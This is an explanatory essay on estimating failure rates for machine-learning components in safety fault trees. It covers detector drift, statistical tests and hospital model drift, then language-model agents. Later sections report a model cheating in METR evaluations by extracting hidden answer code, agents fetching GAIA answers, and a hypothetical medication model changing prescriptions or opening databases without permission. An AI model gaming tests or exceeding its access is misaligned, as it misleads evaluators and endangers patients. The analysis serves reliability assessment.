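The weak point is Pai's inference that the images have identical distributions because they come from the same process, since a process can change over time. Even while an aircraft approaches a single sign, the sign looks about a quarter larger in the last of the 12 images than in the first, so the network is probably less likely to miss it in the last. Pai accepts that the distribution may drift over longer periods, and recommends describing the operational design domain carefully and quoting failure probabilities only for a period in which the inputs should remain stable.

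Measuring performance separately for each operating condition makes it easier to satisfy the assumption that failure rates are stable. For example, a miss rate of 0.1 on wet nights would stay the same if wet nights became twice as common, provided the mix of streets, pedestrians and rain on those nights did not change.

### Rates too low to check

A failure rate can be constant but too low to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies until the first failure would take 114 years. Nobody could expect the inputs to stay the same for that long. If the failure probability varied during a mission, testers would need even more data, because they would have to estimate it separately for each time of interest.

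Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, the same target requires 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs per second but 16 days for one that receives one input per month. Developers of the aircraft's sign detector could replay recordings of thousands of signs in a few hours, but someone would first have to collect the recordings at normal speed.

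Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude from a period without failures. After t₀ hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million hours. Even these figures assume a constant failure rate. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently unlikely are often wrong.

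More modest targets are achievable. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 independent demands without a failure would demonstrate this with 95% confidence.

Detecting a change takes more data than setting an upper limit. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a low failure rate has doubled between two equal periods, at the usual 5% significance level, needs enough data to expect about 23 failures in the first period and 46 in the second. In the pedestrian example, that means about 23,000 dry-daylight encounters in each period. For wet nights, where the miss rate is much higher, about 200 encounters per period are enough. Analysts can therefore check a degraded state for stability much sooner than a nominal one. For a failure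 rate of one per million hours, each period would have to last 23 million hours.

### What can change within a named state

The most common problem is probably that the state's definition omits a condition that affects the failure rate. Suppose the wet-night miss rate of 0.1 is again an average of 0.05 on lit streets and 0.3 on unlit ones, with 20% of encounters on unlit streets. If a town switches off some of its lamps and the unlit share rises to 40%, the wet-night rate rises to 0.15, even though the network and the weather haven't changed. A rain sensor and a clock would still indicate an ordinary wet night.

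Moving to a new place can change many such factors together. Kaindl and Kramer suggest separate input distributions for a Californian highway and an old Italian city, and leave to future work a method for recognising such changes. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They argue that engineers cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

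A pedestrian detector is a somewhat easier case than the programs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, which fail because of obscure combinations of events. Rain and darkness often make a detector worse, and both can be measured. Engineers rely on this when they use the sum over conditions to predict a detector's failure rate in another city. The prediction will still be wrong if the cities differ in ways the conditions do not describe, such as the clothes people wear or how close to crossings cars park.

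Failure rates can also change as people adapt. Dong and colleagues describe software reliability as a user-centred property because it depends on how people behave. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, some may start stepping out when a car is 15 metres away instead of 30. The detector then has fewer frames in which to find them, so its miss rate per encounter rises even if its miss rate per frame does not. Drivers who have come to trust the car may respond more slowly when it hands over control.

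The car's own response to a degraded state can lower the miss rate. A car that slows down on wet nights has more time to detect each person, so it should miss fewer people per encounter. Engineers therefore need to measure the rate with the slowdown active, and measure it again if they change the speed limit.

Finally, the correct answer for an input can change, so an unchanged network can become wrong about an image it used to get right. For example, a country might give an existing road sign a new meaning.

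### Deployed models in hospitals

Hospitals have used predictive models long enough to record how their performance changes. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review focused on the United States, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model over 19 weeks of use. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was about 0.70 overall and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across four successive parts of that period. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one.

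Whether that range reflects a real change depends on the number of patients. If each part included 100 infected and 400 uninfected patients, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.065 between the best and worst parts, close to the observed 0.08. With ten times as many patients, chance would produce a gap of only about 0.02. A stable AUC is also weaker evidence than a stable failure rate. If all the scores rose together, the AUC would stay the same, but more patients would score above a fixed threshold.

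A sepsis model changed more abruptly at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a paper on how a model's accuracy for different groups changes over time, reports that its alerts rose by 43% and that the model was temporarily taken out of use as a result. The increase alone doesn't show whether sepsis became more common or the model's false alarm rate rose. Suppose that 5% of patients had sepsis before the pandemic, and that the model raised an alert for 80% of them and 10% of the others. Alerts would rise by about 43% if the share of patients with sepsis increased to 13%, or if that share stayed at 5% but the false alarm rate increased to 16%, perhaps because many patients with the virus had similar symptoms.

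The review of hospital AI also describes a voice-based monitoring system with a completion rate of 94% for questions about daily activities but less than 10% for questions about treatments. If treatment questions rose from a tenth to half of all questions, overall completion would fall from about 85% to about 50% without any change in either rate.

In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with hospital AI said drift was a common problem. One described a model that worked very well for one group of patients but not for others. The paper lists causes including changes in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware. When a disease becomes more common, the share of patients in each group changes, whereas new hardware can change the error rate within every group.

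An analyst needs to know how the failure rate in a degraded state changes over time while the condition stays fixed, and none of these results shows this. *Emerging algorithmic bias* comes closest in aim, because it calls for developers to keep checking performance for separate groups after deployment. The review reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their models after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous way to detect drift.

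Removing people from a process can also remove the evidence of failure. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that when a model reports X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer find its errors by comparing its reports with a radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images the model called normal. If 0.5% of those images were abnormal, detecting a rise to 1% would take a sample of about 4,600 images in each period. Carmakers have the same problem with pedestrians their detectors miss, and could have people label a random sample of the footage in which the detector found nobody.

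### Evidence from earlier versions

A new version of a network may have a different error on each image, so the failure rate of earlier versions may not apply to it. Kaindl and Kramer note that an appendix to IEC 61508, a general safety standard, describes how to estimate a failure probability from a program's history, but only if the program is exactly the same. Suppose a carmaker updates its network every month, and 1,000 cars each drive 40 hours with each version. A month without failures shows with 95% confidence that the version's failure rate is below about 0.000075 per hour. Under this requirement, failure-free months with earlier versions don't lower that limit.

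Littlewood and Strigini explain why a small change to a program may justify starting its testing again. An attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Engineers can gain confidence in the fix only by running the program for a long time without seeing a failure.

For conventional software, reliability growth models partly solve this problem by using the failure times of successive versions to predict the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, but the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Later improvements needed more testing because the remaining faults appeared less often. Most of these models assume that repairs succeed or that occasional setbacks average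 out. This is doubtful for a retrained network, because retraining to fix one error can change its output on unrelated images.

A good record of past updates is also weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer who starts with no knowledge of how often a development method succeeds and then sees it succeed n times out of n. After ten successful updates, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failing to meet the requirement.

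Developers can learn more by running both networks on the same recordings. Suppose the old network misses 100 of 1,000 wet-night pedestrians and the new one misses 90. If the new network corrects ten misses and adds none, that is good evidence that it does better on similar recordings. If it corrects 60 misses and adds 50, the net gain of ten could easily be due to chance, and the 50 new misses need investigation.

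#### A replacement that is probably better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence in a new system can be based on the system it replaces. In their Bayesian method, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and updates it with test results. Choosing a complete prior is difficult, so they ask the assessor for only a few beliefs. They then find the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the highest expected failure probability.

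In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The columns show different levels of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Each entry is the highest expected failure probability for the new system after it passes the stated number of tests.

| Tests passed | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
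| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Without tests, even 90% confidence leaves an expected failure probability of 0.111, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. Ten successful tests make that possibility very unlikely, but no number of tests can lower the expected failure probability below 0.001. The assessor never said that the old system might be better than that, so under the worst prior neither system is.

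This limit can make the method too pessimistic. With no information about the old system, 10,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure probability. This figure shows how much the tests alone can support, though it is not an expected value. Littlewood and colleagues get lower results when the assessor believes that the old system may be perfect. That belief would be unreasonable for a pedestrian detector that misses one person in ten on wet nights.

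An assessor can instead specify a complete distribution for the old system's failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing this distribution as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure probability of about 0.001. After 10,000 successful tests, reusing its distribution gives 0.000083 for the new system, but the worst case is 0.000138. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is three times the result from reusing the distribution.

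A system can improve in ways that make its remaining weaknesses harder to find. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of demands and the new version fails on 0.02%. A few hundred tests would probably expose the old version's weakness, but the new version could pass thousands without failing.

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that seems no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new conditions would be no harder. A carmaker that moves its detector to a second city makes a similar judgement. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to other claims of this type, such as "proven in use".

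*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for doubt about whether tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure. But they model failures as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same failure probability, so their worst case accounts for uncertainty about the size of the failure rate but not for the possibility that it will change over time.

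These calculations suit components that rarely fail. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1 has only a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Testing the new version directly is simpler for such a degraded state, because 1,000 independent wet-night encounters would be enough to measure a rate of 0.1 to within about two percentage points.

### A test for a constant rate

An analyst with failure counts from several months or sites can check whether a constant rate is plausible. All the counts must refer to the same state, the same network and the same definition of failure. The test has three steps:

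1. Divide the total number of misses by the total number of encounters to get the overall rate p.
2. Multiply p by the number of encounters in each month, nᵢ, to get the expected number of misses.
3. Compare the expected numbers with the actual misses, kᵢ, using the formula below.

X² = Σᵢ (kᵢ − nᵢp)² / [nᵢp(1 − p)]

If the rate is constant and encounters are independent, X² should be close to the number of months minus one. Here is a fictitious example for wet nights, with 180 misses in 1,800 encounters:

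| Month | Encounters | Expected misses | Actual misses | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 200 | 20 | 12 | 3.6 |
| November | 300 | 30 | 21 | 3.0 |
| December | 400 | 40 | 38 | 0.1 |
| January | 400 | 40 | 54 | 5.4 |
| February | 300 | 30 | 38 | 2.4 |
| March | 200 | 20 | 17 | 0.5 |

The total is 15.0, and the expected value is 5. A constant rate would produce a total this high only about 1% of the time. After subtracting the variation due to chance, the estimated standard deviation of the true monthly rate is about 0.025. A fault tree for a future month should therefore use a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 instead of a single value of 0.1.

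Encounters from the same drive may not be independent, which also increases X². If each drive includes five wet-night pedestrians and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, the analyst should divide X² by 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. This gives 10.7, just below the usual 5% threshold of 11.1, so the evidence against a constant rate is much weaker.

If the rate seems to vary, the next step is to divide the state, for example by repeating the test separately for lit and unlit streets. If both rates are stable, the monthly changes came from changes in the mix of streets, and the finer division solves the problem. If neither is stable, the cause may be another hidden condition, a dirty camera, or a change in how people label the recordings.

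X² ignores the order of the months, so it detects gradual drift poorly. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier work on monitoring medical AI with cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up small deviations over time. A simple version keeps a running total of misses above the expected number and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. In the example, the total is 0 for the first three months, then 14, 22 and 19. In practice, the expected rate should come from earlier tests, and engineers usually subtract a small allowance each month to reduce false alarms.

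A result close to the expected value is reassuring only if there are enough failures. With two misses a month, the wet-night rate could double halfway through the winter and the test would probably not detect it. Analysts who test many states can also expect some false alarms, because about one in 20 states with constant rates will fail at the 5% level by chance.

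## Partial failure in language-model components

A pedestrian detector has one task, its outputs are boxes with scores, and its developers decide in advance which roads it will operate on. A language model has none of these limits built in. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program or, as an agent with access to software tools, send emails and change records. An engineer including one in a fault tree has to specify the task, the possible outputs and the operating domain before defining any states.

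*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical definition of reliability does not transfer easily to agents. That definition is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a given period under given conditions. Failure is ambiguous for an agent because the agent may reach the right result unsafely, such as by changing a booking without checking the caller's identity. The operational profile is open-ended because an agent can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. The operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software, data and users change.

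The formula for failure probability changes too. Pai's error indicator e(x) is either 0 or 1 because a fixed detector always gives the same output for the same image. A language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so it may interpret a note correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The indicator e(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and engineers cannot, even in principle, divide all inputs into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

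Rabanser and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure agents' behaviour now, while they develop the formal definitions. That is sensible for a general-purpose agent, but a hospital or airline that needs a model for one job can supply much of the missing definition by restricting the model to that job.

### States for a model that reads medication doses

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read clinical notes and fill in a form with each patient's medications, including the dose, unit and frequency. Each medication that appears in the note or the model's output counts as one demand. The table lists six proposed states, with examples for a note that reads "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily, increased today to 50 mg twice daily".

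| State | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every field matches the note | 50 mg twice daily |
| Incomplete | The completed fields are right, but at least one is visibly blank | 50 mg, with no frequency |
| Abstained | The model gives no dose and refers the note to a pharmacist | "Dose unclear" |
| Wrong but detectable | An automatic check rejects the entry | 50 grams twice daily |
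| Wrong and plausible | The entry is wrong but passes every check | 25 mg twice daily, the old dose |
| Action outside its authority | The model does something it has no permission to do | It changes the prescription itself |

An output can fit more than one row, for example if the model extracts the right dose and also changes the prescription. Assigning each output to the lowest row that fits makes the states mutually exclusive. If the model leaves out a medication, much as a detector might miss a pedestrian, the omission belongs under "wrong and plausible" unless a check catches it, because the finished list looks complete.

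These states do badly on one of the five tests because nobody can tell a correct entry from a plausible wrong one when it arrives. Pharmacists have to label a random sample of notes to find out how common each is. The boundary between detectable and plausible errors also depends on the hospital's checks. If the hospital adds a maximum dose for each drug, some plausible errors become detectable even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone who publishes probabilities for these states should therefore give the versions of both the checks and the model.

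With fictitious numbers for 10,000 medications, the risk could look like this:

| State | Medications | Chance that a wrong dose reaches the patient | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,400 | 0% | 0 |
| Incomplete | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Abstained | 250 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Wrong but detectable | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Wrong and plausible | 48 | 50% | 24 |
| Action outside its authority | 2 | 50% | 1 |
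| All | 10,000 | | 30.5 |

The 1% accounts for mistakes by the pharmacist who takes over, and the 50% is based on the assumption that staff notice half of the remaining errors. Plausible errors affect fewer than one medication in 200 but cause 79% of the wrong doses. An accuracy of 94% is a poor measure of this risk, since most of the other 6% goes to a pharmacist.

The error rate depends on the unit counted, as it does for frames and encounters. At 48 plausible errors per 10,000 medications, a patient with ten medications has a 4.7% chance of at least one such error on their list if errors are independent. The chance is lower if the errors cluster in a few badly written notes.

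The last state differs from the others because the hospital can almost eliminate it without improving the model. If the software doesn't allow the model to change prescriptions, an unauthorised change requires the permission system to fail as well as the model, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate.

### When the whole service gets worse

The six states describe individual outputs. A hospital that uses a model over the internet also depends on the company running it, and the service can get worse for many users at once without any visible fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025.

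The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August unexpectedly made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests.

The second bug occasionally made the servers produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in a program. The third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations for the chips it runs on, and could remove the most likely next word from consideration. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

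In a risk model, a degraded service is best treated as a condition, like rain for a pedestrian detector. The probability of each output state s is then the sum of P(d) P(s | d) over all conditions, where P(d) is the share of requests that the service handles in condition d and P(s | d) is the probability of s in that condition. If misrouting raises the rate of plausible errors from 0.48% to 5% and affects 0.8% of requests, the average rate rises only to 0.52%. The hospital would need about 600,000 labelled medications from each period, before and after the change, for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If misrouting affects 16% of requests, the average rate is 1.2%, and about 2,500 from each period would be enough.

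Anthropic had similar difficulty detecting the problem. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, a month after it appeared. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports mitigations for all the identified causes by 12 September.

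The size of the problem depends on whether one counts users or requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted, but the share of requests misrouted could have been much lower. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 50 requests would have a 33% chance of at least one misrouting. In practice, the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. A hospital that processed a whole ward's notes in one session could have had a long run of degraded outputs while another hospital had none.

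The misrouting rate also differed between platforms serving the same model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A test on Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, so the operating conditions should include the platform.

The second bug affected Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models during the same days in August, which matters when one language model checks another. If Opus extracted the doses and Sonnet checked them, an AND gate that multiplied their separate error rates would not account for this shared cause. The fault tree therefore needs a separate basic event for service degradation. Pai's argument for a constant failure rate does not rule out such degradation, because it requires a fixed function from input to output. For an online model, that function includes the routing, the compiler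 and the method of choosing words, all of which can change while the network stays the same.

Anthropic's percentages can't be used directly in a fault tree because they are mostly shares of requests or users exposed to a bug. The company does not report how many answers became wrong as a result, so the percentages give an idea of P(d) but not of P(s | d). Anthropic says it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by sending a fixed set of labelled notes through the service every day.

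### How to score a forbidden shortcut

Estimates of how long a task a model can complete depend on how evaluators score runs in which the model breaks the rules. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to improve the result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

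| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed property of the model.

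With a separate state, the analyst doesn't have to label these attempts "success" or "failure". Suppose the medication model is allowed to read only the clinical note, but it opens the pharmacy's database and copies the dose from there. The dose is right, which matters to the patient, but the run provides no evidence that the model can read notes and shows that it will open records without permission. The six-state scheme classifies the run as an action outside the model's authority, with its own probability of harm. As with the bands of recall, moving such runs to another state leaves the total risk unchanged only if the analyst recalculates the average harm in both states.

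Cheating has also affected research on reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes updated results from Rabanser and colleagues, reports many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted answers to the GAIA test. The agents could also reach a file containing the correct answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that hosted them.

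METR has published newer results since June. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the new set includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but people have to judge whether a design is useful, so the measured failure rate on tasks like this depends partly on how strict the judges are.

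### Half the time or four times in five

The required success rate matters as much as the scoring. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who wants 80% success therefore has to limit the model to tasks less than a tenth as long.

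METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length, and the two published points are enough to extend it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.585 × ln(289 / t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task length in minutes. The horizon falls to about 7 minutes at 90% success and about 7 seconds at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation that assumes the curve keeps its shape far outside the range between the two points. But it illustrates why a 50% horizon is of little use in a fault tree, where analysts usually want failure probabilities well below 1%.

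The original set also contained few long tasks. METR (2026) later increased the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for recent models.

Results may be worse on real work, because benchmark tasks can differ from a system's operational profile. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results suggest. He attributes the difference partly to selection, because benchmarks need tasks that evaluators can grade mechanically, and real work is often messier.

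### Eight attempts at the same task

An average success rate also doesn't measure whether the same inputs fail every time. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts, and a hospital runs each note through it eight times. If every note has the same 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, all eight runs succeed for 0.9⁸, or 43%, of notes. If the model always fails on the same 10% of notes and always succeeds on the rest, all eight succeed for 90% of notes.

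To measure where agents fall between these extremes, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

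Their outcome consistency score is:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, and p̂_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same result, and the score approaches 0 as the results approach an even split. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, but the current version gives 0.36 to a task that succeeds in four of five runs.

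Across the 15 agents, Princeton reports outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent can score high by failing consistently, as the least accurate agent does: it succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, because it fails most tasks on every run. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.85, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between two attempts at the same task, after allowing for the small number of runs. If a model with 90% average success had the same correlation, and its success rates across tasks followed a beta distribution, it would succeed at about 82% of tasks in all eight of eight attempts.

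Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one which fails unpredictably, because developers can find those tasks and add safeguards. This is true if someone can recognise the tasks in advance. Otherwise, random failures may be easier to manage. For example, a hospital might have a model with a 10% error rate read each note five times, then accept the majority answer. Independent errors would leave at most 0.9% of notes wrong, but if the model always fails on the same notes, 10% stay wrong however many times it reads them.

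Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each kind of error. They asked a model three times for one researcher's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so a user who repeated the question would have noticed a problem. When they asked the same model ten times to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. If the medication model abstained when its runs disagreed, it could avoid many plausible errors, but it would still give an old dose that it picks every time.

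#### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Rabanser and colleagues also tested robustness, which they define as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. When they reworded instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, the 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96. This matters in hospitals, where two doctors may write the same prescription quite differently. At a ratio of 0.8, a model that is 90% accurate on tidy notes is only 72% accurate on untidy ones.

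The agents coped better with simulated faults in their tools, such as timeouts, and most scored close to 1. However, these scores are weak evidence that agents handle frequent faults well, because few faults would have reached the agents. The test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published procedure, the software then retries up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault survives all three retries with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

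Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A model that is always right is also consistent, but the researchers argue that accuracy ensures reliability only when it is nearly perfect, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

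The medication system would be much safer if its model abstained when unsure, but common tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because people often prefer confident answers.

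The medication example shows how this incentive can cause harm. Suppose developers retrain the model to guess in the 250 cases where it used to abstain, and it gives 200 correct answers and 50 wrong but plausible ones. Accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, which would improve its benchmark score, but the expected number of wrong doses also rises, from 30.5 to 53 per 10,000 medications.

With these assumptions, the hospital can derive the confidence threshold from the consequences. Abstaining leads to a wrong dose 1% of the time, while a plausible error does so 50% of the time. A guess with probability c of being right is safer only if:

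(1 − c) × 0.5 < 0.01

The model should therefore answer only when c is above 0.98. A benchmark that rewarded this behaviour would have to subtract 49 points for each wrong answer. The calculation leaves out the pharmacist's time, and including it might justify a lower threshold for drugs where an error does little harm.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why some false answers appear before any such scoring. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. This applies less directly to medication extraction, because the note normally contains the answer. But the same risk arises when a note contains only "continue usual dose of metoprolol" and the model fills in a common dose.

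#### Better calibrated, but poor at spotting errors

A threshold of 0.98 works only if the model's confidence is informative. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because companies that sell access to leading models often do not reveal the models' internal probabilities.

Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. The tracker's calibration score, which is 1 minus the expected calibration error, ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 agents. But the agents' confidence is a much poorer guide to which of their answers are wrong. The AUC for separating successes from failures by confidence ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent ties for the lowest AUC, at 0.54.

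If confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and errors are rare, withholding the least confident 10% of answers would catch about 13% of errors at an AUROC of 0.54 and 37% at 0.75. The confidence threshold in the earlier four-outcome table caught 75% of errors by withholding the same share of outputs.

These values may slightly understate what the agents can do. The published formula gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same confidence score, and ties are likely if an agent often answers with round numbers such as 90 or 95. However, the published graphs of accuracy against coverage show a similar pattern for τ-bench. Withholding low-confidence answers helped most models no more than withholding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models gained something from abstaining.

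Errors in the answer key can also distort calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for almost all agents, because some agents had been confident and right on tasks the benchmark marked as failures. A hospital would have the same problem if the pharmacists who label its test notes sometimes misread them.

### From severity scores to a fault tree

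Rabanser and colleagues come close to measuring partial failure states for language-model agents. Another language model, GPT-4o, reviews each run for violations of rules, such as issuing the wrong refund or exposing another customer's data, and rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10. The researchers group the ratings into low, medium and high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and calculate:

risk = P(violation) × average severity of violations

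One agent in the tracker breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, which gives a risk of 0.032. Violation rates across the 15 agents range from 1% to 33%. According to the paper, most violations are of low to moderate severity, but nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above 0.5 in the tracker, which is possible only if some of their violations are in the high category.

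The categories depend on debatable thresholds. The instructions to GPT-4o label ratings of 6 to 8 "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers then classify ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so such an exposure gets a weight of 0.5. Under these weights, four minor errors also count as much as one deleted database. To estimate harm, an analyst would have to replace the weights with probabilities of actual consequences, as in the medication table.

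This is a measured, graded description of failure, but it is not a fault tree. The rates come from benchmark tasks rather than an operational profile, and a language model that itself makes errors assigns the grades. The severity levels also do not separate a plausible error from one that a check would catch, the distinction that matters most for the medication model. The hierarchical model by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues is closer to a conventional reliability calculation. It estimates how likely a language model is to fail on each kind of task, but does not divide failures into states like these six.

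A hospital could measure some of these states itself for one narrow use. If pharmacists labelled 10,000 independent medications and found 48 plausible errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 0.35% to 0.64%, which is precise enough for a basic event. If they also found two actions outside the model's authority, the interval for that rate would be about 0.002% to 0.07%, a thirtyfold range. The hospital would learn more about that state by testing the permission system directly than by labelling more notes.
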